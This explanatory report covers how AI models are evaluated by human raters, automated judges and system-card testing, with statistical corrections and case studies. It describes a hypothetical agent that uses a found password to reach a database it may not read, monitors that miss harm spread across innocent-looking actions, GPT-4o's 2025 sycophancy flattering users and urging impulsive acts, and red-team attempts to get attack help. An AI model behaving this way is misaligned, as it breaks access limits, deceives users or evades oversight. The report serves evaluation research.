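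In the DICES data, Google's safety specialists were usually stricter than the crowd. A gap like this changes how many failures a developer counts, but it changes which model looks safer only if one model produces more of the conversations that the crowd wrongly accepts.

Neither study compared pharmacists or lawyers with a crowd. The original warfarin pair is fairly easy for a generalist to judge, but suppose both responses warn against ibuprofen, and one suggests paracetamol while the other suggests aspirin. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and a generalist who doesn't know that has no reason to prefer either response. A generalist may likewise not know that a contract clause is void in a particular country.

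Experts add less when judging whether a refusal sounds cold or an explanation is easy to follow, and they have tastes of their own. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, reports that experts, other people and language models differ in the personality traits they reward. It is sensible to let the crowd judge tone and clarity and have a specialist check the facts, at least for answers where a mistake could hurt someone.

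### More time, better sources and smaller questions

Giving people more time should help when the answer is in the material they are given. In the story task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But paying someone to read for 15 minutes instead of three costs five times as much per judgement.

Time helps raters less when they can't check the facts. Sharma and colleagues didn't let their workers use the internet, so their results are a poor guide to how well people would do with a reference book. Access to sources isn't enough either. Raters in the Google DeepMind experiment could search the web and were still wrong a quarter of the time. Practice may help more. Individual accuracy rose to 82.7% when Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters in a later round, although some of the less accurate people may have stopped taking part.

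The experiments on tone showed that asking about accuracy separately doesn't make people better at finding factual errors. People's overall choices also partly reflect accuracy. In a small check in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them equal. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they chose the answer that a language model had scored as more correct.

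A developer can also have raters judge an answer in smaller pieces, as Google DeepMind did when it asked about one sentence at a time. Raters can check a single claim more easily than a whole page, but this method can't reveal omissions. If an answer about warfarin leaves out the warning, every sentence in it may still be true, so someone also has to read the whole answer and look for what is missing.

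### Help from an AI assistant

Another option is to give raters an assistant that looks for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. For code with naturally occurring model mistakes, people preferred critiques from such models to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI had paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

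The critic models sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a person to reject a correct program. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. In OpenAI's tests, a second person preferred the critiques of assisted trainers to those of unassisted trainers more than 60% of the time. The counts of real and invented bugs are better evidence than this result, which is also based on human preference and may also have favored confident critiques.

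Jain and colleagues examined which kinds of help work. Their assistant divided a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was lowest.

Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a clear improvement. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Quotations alone gave a smaller benefit when the assistant was right (79.3%, up from 71.3%) but did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

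Google DeepMind also warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who gets an AI assistant's answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), explanations by language models changed how plausible people found a statement. A developer that gives raters an assistant should therefore include some items with known answers and measure how often raters follow the assistant when it is wrong.

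The best results came from dividing the work between the AI and the human raters. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, well above the human majority. The researchers accepted its verdict when it was confident and used the human majority for the 280 sentences it was unsure about, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters had quotations to help them, accuracy reached 91.3%.

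Most of the errors left in the best system were on sentences where the AI was confident and nobody reviewed its verdict. The published percentages imply about 125 such mistakes, or about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show the developer how common these mistakes are.

Assistance also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In the later round, quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence level, made raters less accurate. Help that suits new workers may therefore need to change once they are good at the task.

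### Long agent runs

All of these methods depend on a person being able to read what the model produced. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may open files, run commands and send messages for hours before it returns a short result. A rater who sees only the result can't judge how the agent got it.

Suppose two agents each prepare a sales report. One finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to open a database it has no permission to read. Its report has more complete figures, so raters prefer it, and the agent's win rate rises because it broke the rules. Giving raters more time or adding a second rater wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with the report itself.

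The full log can be too long for raters to read. At 15 seconds per action, a rater would need more than eight hours to read a run of 2,000 actions. A random sample of 50 actions would have only a 2.5% chance of including the one that used the password. Even if the sample included it, the action might look like an ordinary login to a rater who didn't know whose password it was. Harm can also be spread over several actions, such as copying a file, renaming it and sending it to an outside address, none of which looks suspicious alone.

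An automated monitor could select suspicious actions and show them to raters with the surrounding part of the log. The experiments with the fact-checking assistant suggest hiding the monitor's verdict until raters have formed their own view. But those experiments used single sentences that a person could check online, and the result may not apply to logs. Raters would also never see an action that the monitor classified as harmless with high confidence.

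Comparative rating can still be useful for judging a single decision within a run. A developer could show raters what two agents did when they were denied access to the same database. If one asked for permission and the other searched for a password, most people could choose the safer response within a minute. Someone would first have to find that moment in the logs, or design a test that puts both agents in that situation.

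## How small human samples check automated judges

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of responses without tiring, so developers now give most comparisons to automated judges and use people mainly to check them. The human sample is often very small, sometimes one rater judging 100 pairs, and the usual agreement figure makes it look like stronger evidence than it is.

### How a judge works and why judges took over

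To get a verdict on the warfarin question, the developer's software fills in a template with the user's question, responses A and B, and a rubric, a list of criteria such as warning about drug interactions. The judge usually writes its reasoning and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, which the software extracts and counts. *FairJudge* (2026) divides the record of each judgement into six parts: the task, any reference information, the two answers, the rubric, the reasoning and the final judgement.

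The instructions can be very short. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which of two answers it was more confident was correct, which worked surprisingly well even with a weak judge. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Yet when it compared other models' answers to those questions, the resulting ranking put only 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, versus 38% when it marked each answer right or wrong separately. Comparisons gave better rankings than separate marks for three of the four weak judges in the experiment.

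Automated judges are also cheaper than human raters. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. At the $16 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their raters, a two-minute comparison by one person costs about 53 cents in wages. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that judges also allow continuous monitoring and rapid iteration, since a developer can rerun the whole evaluation after every change to the model.

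Automated judges are also attractive because they are easier to keep constant. A crowd hired next month will contain different people, while the developer can keep the same judge and the same prompt. The verdicts can still vary from run to run. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when its word choice was partly random. A judge that always gives the same verdict can also be consistently wrong. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation*, most developers of evaluation systems nevertheless treat the judge's output as the truth, or adjust it with rules of thumb such as combining the answers to several versions of the prompt.

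### How often judges agree with people

The method became popular in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, and reported that strong model judges often agreed with people. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) reanalyzed 120 MT-Bench comparisons that three experts had judged. Two experts gave the same answer 66% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.49. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the comparisons, and the weakest of the six models, all from 2024, matched it on 52%. These figures look low partly because there were three possible answers, so a rater who called a tie disagreed with one who saw a slight difference.

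More recent figures are higher. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as a native speaker in 77% to 78% of comparisons, again with ties allowed. The questions and raters were different, so the increase doesn't measure how much judges have improved.

### A validation step by step

Yoon and colleagues tested whether safety training makes chatbots less useful in some languages than in others. They compared each of four open models with a copy whose weights had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The questions sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The "safety cost" in each language was the edited copy's win rate when the judge considered only helpfulness.

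For Gemma 3, this cost was on average 19 percentage points higher in five other languages than in English, and for Qwen2.5 it was 11 points higher. Llama 3.3 showed hardly any difference, and for Qwen3 the cost was higher in English. All these results depended on GPT-5-mini's verdicts, which the researchers checked as follows:

1. The judge compared each pair twice, with the responses in opposite positions, and rated how much better the winner was. The researchers averaged the two results.
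2. They took about 100 pairs each in English, Korean and Chinese, and excluded a few that they considered inherently ambiguous.
3. One native speaker of each language, a volunteer with experience of annotation, saw the same question and responses but not the judge's verdict, and chose A, B or a tie.
4. The researchers calculated raw agreement and kappa, then separated disagreements about ties from cases where the judge and the volunteer picked opposite winners.

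The published percentages imply these counts:

| Language | Pairs | Same winner | Both called a tie | Only one called a tie | Opposite winners | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 53 | 23 | 18 | 4 | 78% | 0.66 |
| Korean | 98 | 65 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 77% | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 96 | 60 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 77% | 0.65 |

Of the 67 disagreements, 47 were about whether to call a tie. When the judge and the volunteer both named a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge was responding to something people also notice, and that it still worked reasonably well in Korean and Chinese.

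The sample is too small to show that the judge is equally good in all three languages. With about 100 pairs, raw agreement has a margin of error of roughly eight points, and the English kappa of 0.66 is consistent with true values from about 0.53 to 0.78. If the judge agreed with Korean speakers ten points less often than with English speakers, a sample this size might easily not show it.

Each language had only one volunteer, so nobody knows how often two native speakers would have agreed. If two Korean speakers would also agree on 77% of these pairs, the judge is about as good as a second speaker, but if they would agree on 95%, it is much worse. The volunteer may also have unusual tastes. No native speaker checked the judge's verdicts in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai, three of the five non-English languages.

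Agreement also doesn't show the direction of the judge's errors. The judge and the volunteer picked opposite winners on 20 pairs. If the judge picked the edited copy in ten and the original in the other ten, the errors would cancel out. If it picked the edited copy in all 20, the errors would raise the safety cost by about seven points, but kappa would be the same.

A comparison between languages is reliable only if the judge's bias is similar in each. A rough calculation from the counts in the table gives a margin of error of about nine points for the difference in bias between Korean and English. Qwen2.5's safety cost was 12 points higher in Korean than in English, so a difference in bias could account for much of that gap. Gemma 3's gap of 20 points is harder to explain this way.

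Yoon and colleagues also ran checks that needed no volunteers. In one, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged 1,800 of the comparisons again, and the average gap between Korean and English fell only from 12.7 to 10.5 points. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But OpenAI built both judges, so they may share some biases, and agreement between them can't replace the missing raters.

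### What sways a judge

*Metric Match* (2026) lists three well-known biases in automated judges, which may favour an answer because of its position, its length or its similarity to their own writing.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored how susceptible four judges were to 12 biases, with higher scores meaning more bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.8 on position bias, while three newer models scored between 7.9 and 9.6. Judging every pair in both orders, as Yoon and colleagues did, takes twice as many judgements but stops the remaining bias from favouring either model. For example, a judge that always picks the first response would give each model one win.

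The effect of length is harder to interpret because longer answers may be better. Yoon and colleagues repeated their analysis using only pairs in which neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Gemma 3's average gap between English and the other languages fell from 19 points to 13, and Qwen2.5's fell from 11 to 8, so differences in length accounted for roughly 30% of the original gaps. Some of the difference in length may have been useful detail that the safety training had removed.

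*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that correcting a judge for length reduced its success at finding the best summaries in a collection of news summaries from 52% to 43%. People had given the longer summaries in that collection higher scores, with a correlation of 0.79. Only a human sample can show whether people, like the judge, favor longer responses on a particular set of prompts.

Developers can also warn the judge about a bias or ask it to reconsider. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Gemma 4 was right on 76% of test pairs designed to expose a preference for long answers, and on 92% after it had criticised its own first verdict. However, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that a corrected judge may start calling ties when one answer is moderately better, which would hide real improvements. To guard against this, developers can compare the judge with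 the same human sample before and after the correction.

A judge model's bias toward answers from its own model family matters most when a developer uses its own model to compare its chatbot with a competitor's. The bias should largely cancel out when the judge compares two snapshots of the same model. Remeli and Hardt, whose judges mostly came from OpenAI, added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for answers from the judge's family, and the ranking of models barely changed. They don't conclude that the bias is absent. It can shift a win rate by several points without changing which model comes first.

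Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat their last sentence or the whole question. Remeli and Hardt also found that this repetition, a less familiar influence, can affect the judge's verdict. They took 500 pairs of answers and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer in each pair. OpenAI's o3 had been choosing answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the repetition was added to A and rose to 81% when it was added to B.

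When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, repetition had no clear effect on the judge's choice, apparently because the judge relied on correctness instead. But in almost 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something else. Models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate, so the judge's bias against repetition helped it rank the models correctly. That bias would be a poor guide in a safety test, where a dangerous answer that stops cleanly could beat an equally dangerous one that repeats itself, or a developer could win more comparisons just by fixing the repetition.

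### Can the judge replace a rater?

A kappa of 0.65 doesn't tell a developer whether to stop hiring raters, because there is no agreed pass mark. Calderon and colleagues suggest asking whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its own members does. Their test needs at least three people, who usually have to judge between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the rater left out.
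2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the judge's. Call these two proportions $\rho^f$ and $\rho^h$.
3. Test whether the judge's proportion is significantly higher than the rater's minus an allowance, $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
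4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose two of three raters choose response B for the warfarin question, and the third chooses A. If the judge chooses B, it does better than the third rater when that rater is left out, because the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither. When either of the others is left out, the two remaining raters disagree, so the judge and the left-out rater each match one of them and the item counts as a draw.

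Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. With simple prompts without examples, no model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like a comparison of chatbots. Results also varied within a dataset. With images of skin lesions, the models tested could replace a rater for questions about colour but struggled with shape. A developer should therefore run the test separately for safety, tone and accuracy. Newer models may do better, but they would need to be tested.

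The test becomes unreliable when people disagree a lot. If three raters and the judge all tossed a coin for every pair, the judge would do no worse than any rater. With 100 pairs and an allowance of 0.2, it would almost always pass, and with 0.1 it would pass roughly half the time. Disagreement can also make a sound judge fail on a small sample, because it adds noise to the comparison. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the agreement between raters, and to use a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

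This problem also affects professionals. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with people who had marked the errors in translations. On some tasks, the models agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. But in a test with two language pairs, every level of agreement on the overall scores was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

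In the clearest example, people judged which passages contained no errors, and their agreement scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.15 against the same people, which was significantly better but still nearly useless. Almaghout and colleagues note that the warning about low human agreement applies to their own results. In a case like this, the developer needs clearer guidelines or a different question before it can learn much about the judge.

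### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

A judge that fails the replacement test may still be useful if the developer can measure its average error and subtract it. Suppose a judge compares a new model with its predecessor on 10,000 pairs of responses and prefers the new model in 62% of them. On a separate random sample of 300 pairs, both the judge and people make a choice, without ties:

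| | People prefer the new model | People prefer the old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the new model | 144 | 39 | 183 |
| Judge prefers the old model | 21 | 96 | 117 |
| Total | 165 | 135 | 300 |

The judge agrees with people on 240 of the 300 pairs, or 80%. But its mistakes favor the new model more often than the other model, so it picks the new model 61% of the time, while people pick it 55% of the time.

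The correction follows from a simple identity. Let $J$ be 1 when the judge prefers the new model and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be the same for people. Since $H = J + (H - J)$ for every pair, the average of $H$ equals the average of $J$ plus the average gap between them. The developer can estimate the first average from many cheap judgements and the gap from a few expensive ones:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{J}_{10{,}000} + (\bar{H}_{300} - \bar{J}_{300}) = 62\% + (55\% - 61\%) = 56\%$$

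Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The estimate is one point higher than the human figure because the judge chose the new model slightly less often on the 300 pairs than on the 10,000, which suggests that the small sample was, by chance, a little unfavourable to it.

The two sets of pairs are separate, so their variances add up:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{10{,}000} + \frac{\text{Var}(H - J)}{300} = \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.20 - 0.06^2}{300}$$

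The judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, and the average gap between them is 6 percentage points. Combining the judge's verdicts with the 300 human choices gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the human choices alone. The 95% interval runs from 51% to 61%. The judge's 10,000 verdicts alone would give an interval of 61% to 63%, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong value.

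To get a standard error of 2.6 points from people alone, the developer would need about 365 human choices. The 10,000 machine judgements have therefore saved it 65. Running the judge on a million pairs would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 pairs that people rated. A more accurate judge makes a much bigger difference:

| Agreement between judge and people | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human choices |
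|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9 | 295 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 365 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 700 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 1,300 |

These figures assume that the average gap shrinks in proportion to the disagreement. At 75%, the judge actually makes the estimate slightly worse than the 300 human choices alone. A refinement avoids this by giving the judge less weight:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{H}_{300} + w(\bar{J}_{10{,}000} - \bar{J}_{300})$$

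A weight of 1 gives the simple version and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 2.3 points and saves about 160 human choices instead of 65. This gain is useful, but people still have to make most of the choices they would have made without a judge.

Removing the bias matters more than the saving. A developer that relied on the judge alone would report a 62% win rate, and however many more machine judgements it collected, it would not learn that people's preference was much weaker.

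### When to collect a new sample

It would be convenient to measure the six-point gap once and subtract it from every later result, but the gap changes with the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship between the judge's win rate, $p$, and the human one, $\pi$:

$$p = \pi q_1 + (1 - \pi)(1 - q_0)$$

Here $q_1$ is the chance that the judge picks the new model when people do, and $q_0$ is the chance that it picks the old one when people do. In the example, these are 144/165, or 87%, and 96/135, or 71%. If people had no preference between the two models, a judge with the same error rates would still pick the new one 58% of the time. If people preferred the new model 70% of the time, the judge would also pick it 70% of the time, so subtracting six points would make a correct result wrong.

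The judge's error rates can change too. A new snapshot may write longer answers that the judge rates higher than people do. Rewording the rubric or switching to a newer version of the judge has similar effects, even if the new judge is better overall. The developer therefore needs a new human sample whenever it changes the models, the prompts, the rubric or the judge. It must also draw the sample at random from the same kinds of pairs that the judge is rating. If raters see only the easy pairs, the measured gap between their ratings and the judge's will probably be too small.

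Even a fresh sample corrects only the judge's average bias. A six-point average could also come from a judge with no bias on four-fifths of the prompts and a 30-point bias on the fifth that concern medication. The correction would fix the overall win rate but leave the judge's results on medication badly wrong. Only about 60 of the 300 pairs would concern medication, which is enough to notice a bias that large but not a moderate one. A developer that cares most about medication should have people rate more of those pairs and calculate their correction separately.

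All these methods treat people's choices as the standard, so they can't correct a mistake that people also make. If the raters and the judge both prefer a confident but false answer, the measured gap stays at zero. If the judge rejects the false answer and the raters prefer it, as can easily happen with factual questions, the correction counts the judge's right answer as an error and moves the estimate towards the raters' mistake. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than the majority of raters, so adjusting its verdicts to match theirs would have made the results worse. For questions like the one about warfarin, a pharmacist should rate the 300 pairs.

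## Where people still compare outputs before a model is released

In 2022, Anthropic's crowd workers helped make its models less harmful by making the comparisons used to train them and by comparing the finished models with one another. Constitutional AI, a method the company's researchers published that December, used a language model to make the training comparisons, but people still compared the finished models.

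In the first stage, a helpful but unguarded model answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer against a principle from a written list, called the "constitution", and then rewrite it. They train the model further on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. The AI's choices replaced crowd workers' judgements of harm in the preference data, while people still judged helpfulness.

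To test the new assistant, the researchers had crowd workers talk with it and the older ones and choose between their responses. They told the workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. This rule discouraged empty refusals, but it also favored the new assistant, which the researchers had designed to explain itself. They suspected that the rule had lowered the scores of their older, more evasive models.

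Using people for the final comparison made the test less circular. A model that has learned an AI's standard of harm should do well with a judge that applies the same standard, but that result wouldn't show whether people agree.

### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

Anthropic's Opus 5 card mentions crowd workers in only one short passage. Anthropic repeated that passage almost word for word in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards, reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the introductory section, where the passage had appeared in earlier cards, had not meaningfully changed.

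The passage includes no numbers, names of the models compared, or findings from the workers' comparisons. The "preference selection" it lists presumably means choosing between responses, but those choices may all go into training data.

The cards are more specific about experts. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran most evaluations in-house and used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons risks. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials for these risks because it had concluded the model was no more capable in this area than the earlier Mythos 5. Its general policy allows it to skip such expensive tests when they are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

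The automated tests alone could not have supported that conclusion, since Opus 5 did about as well on them as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. On a virology test that includes images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test for its September card, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The company considers neither gap meaningful.

It relied instead on additional evidence, including a side-by-side comparison of outputs from a much longer task. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after the model dropped part of the goal, and the other produced nothing. Three runs are a very small sample, but the difference was easy to see in the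 outputs.

Experts again took part in the biological and chemical tests for Mythos 5.1. They developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). Two chemistry experts rated it equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or lower than Mythos 5.

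Anthropic also had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still had a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model missed.

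The practice continued through the autumn. For Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in this area. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' plans without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

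Crowd workers couldn't replace the PhD scientists and weapons specialists in these exercises. They seem better suited to filling a gap in the September card's testing for harmful manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test measures the effect on simulated people instead of real ones. Crowd workers could compare how persuasive two messages are, but the developer would have to show them propaganda.

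### The flattery that users liked

OpenAI has described in more detail what happens when different checks disagree. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model like this might congratulate a user who said they had stopped taking warfarin because they felt fine.

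The update combined several changes that had each looked good in separate tests, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, produced generally good results. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

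OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between responses shown side by side, and how much people used the chatbot. The users seemed to like the new model.

Experienced model designers at OpenAI also spent time talking with the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

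OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease, and released the new version of GPT‑4o because users had liked it. By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

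Human comparison failed here, as did automated testing. In the A/B test, people chose between responses, and their choices led to the wrong conclusion. The test also relied partly on the same kind of feedback used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

OpenAI doesn't mention a paid crowd in its description of the review process it used at the time, but a crowd might not have done better. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people who read somebody else's opinion chose a flattering reply about half the time, so asking which response was better could easily have produced a tie. Asking whether the model had agreed with something it should have challenged would probably have worked better, but somebody at OpenAI would have needed to suspect the problem first.

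Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to add tests for sycophancy. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it was automatically scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% in responses to free users and 75% in responses to paying ones.

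### Choosing the safer of two models

The GPT-5 card also describes a safety test that closely resembles the comparative rating in this report, but used specialists instead of crowd workers. OpenAI recruited 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. The testers tried to get help planning violent attacks, asking about subjects such as deadly weapons and the security of sensitive sites. Some claimed to be officials or to need the information for safety reasons.

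For each message, the interface generated responses from GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, without naming either. Throughout the conversation, the testers rated which response was safer, and at the end they wrote a detailed assessment. This let them look for new weaknesses while comparing the two models.

Raters judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. OpenAI attributes this to differences in how much detail the answers gave and to a new kind of safety training, which teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing only between answering fully and refusing. For example, GPT-5 might explain in general terms how security guards work without describing how to get past them.

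The interval is probably too narrow. It is about as wide as one from 4,450 independent comparisons, but 25 testers would each have to make nearly 180 comparisons to reach that number. OpenAI adjusted the ratings by conversation and user but did not explain how, or say whether the interval accounts for similar choices by the same person. If two choices by one tester had a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, 4,450 comparisons would give an interval of about 59% to 71%, which would still put GPT-5 clearly ahead.

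The card also describes the effect as large, with a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.61. That figure compares 65.1% with the remaining 34.9% of the same result. Comparing 65.1% with the 50% expected from equally safe models gives an *h* of about 0.31. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so neither value counts as large.

Like any win rate, this one doesn't show that either model was safe. OpenAI also used the conversations to improve its safeguards.

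This exercise was part of a larger programme in which more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours. Separately, Microsoft had more than 70 of its own specialists test GPT-5's reasoning model and used software to generate almost a million hostile conversations. Microsoft judged the model safer than o3 in most areas, but found room for improvement in how it responded to some people who seemed to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had seen similar results with earlier models.

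### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle sensitive conversations better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal responses or advised on policy, and others rated responses from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 responses and found fewer undesired responses from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

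OpenAI measured the changes in three ways:

| Topic | Responses that clinicians reviewed | Fall in undesired responses, according to clinicians | Failures in automated test, August → October | Estimated fall in real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% | 73% → 8% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 23% → 9% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% → 3% | 80% |

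All three columns show an improvement, but the automated tests suggest a much bigger one than the clinicians found, especially on emotional reliance. This gap doesn't prove that the automated grader's scores were too high, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

The choice of prompts could explain some of it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Such tests leave plenty of room for improvement and may miss mistakes that the old models didn't make. The tests didn't exist when the August model was released. OpenAI ran them on that model two months later, and it failed 73% of the mental health test.

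OpenAI gives only the percentage fall, so it is also hard to judge how certain the clinicians' result is. Suppose the clinicians reviewed equal numbers of responses from each model in the first row. A fall in undesirable responses from 40% for GPT-4o to 24% for the new model would be far too large to be chance, but a fall from 10% to 6% could be luck.

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That would mean a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5 if half the responses were undesirable, or about 0.1 to 0.3 if only a fifth were. Experts can recognise a bad answer to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, but they disagree about how much to reassure the person and how quickly to suggest a doctor.

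OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company therefore had to pick difficult conversations for the clinicians to review, and it warns that the failure rates in its automated tests don't represent everyday use.

### Models grading models

Most other safety results in the GPT-5 system card come from grading by AI models. OpenAI uses these graders to decide whether a response breaks its content policies, whether a claim is true and whether a model has deceived the user. In one set of factual tests, o3 checked its own claims as well as those of the GPT-5 models. GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, so any bias o3 had towards its own answers wasn't strong enough to hide the improvement.

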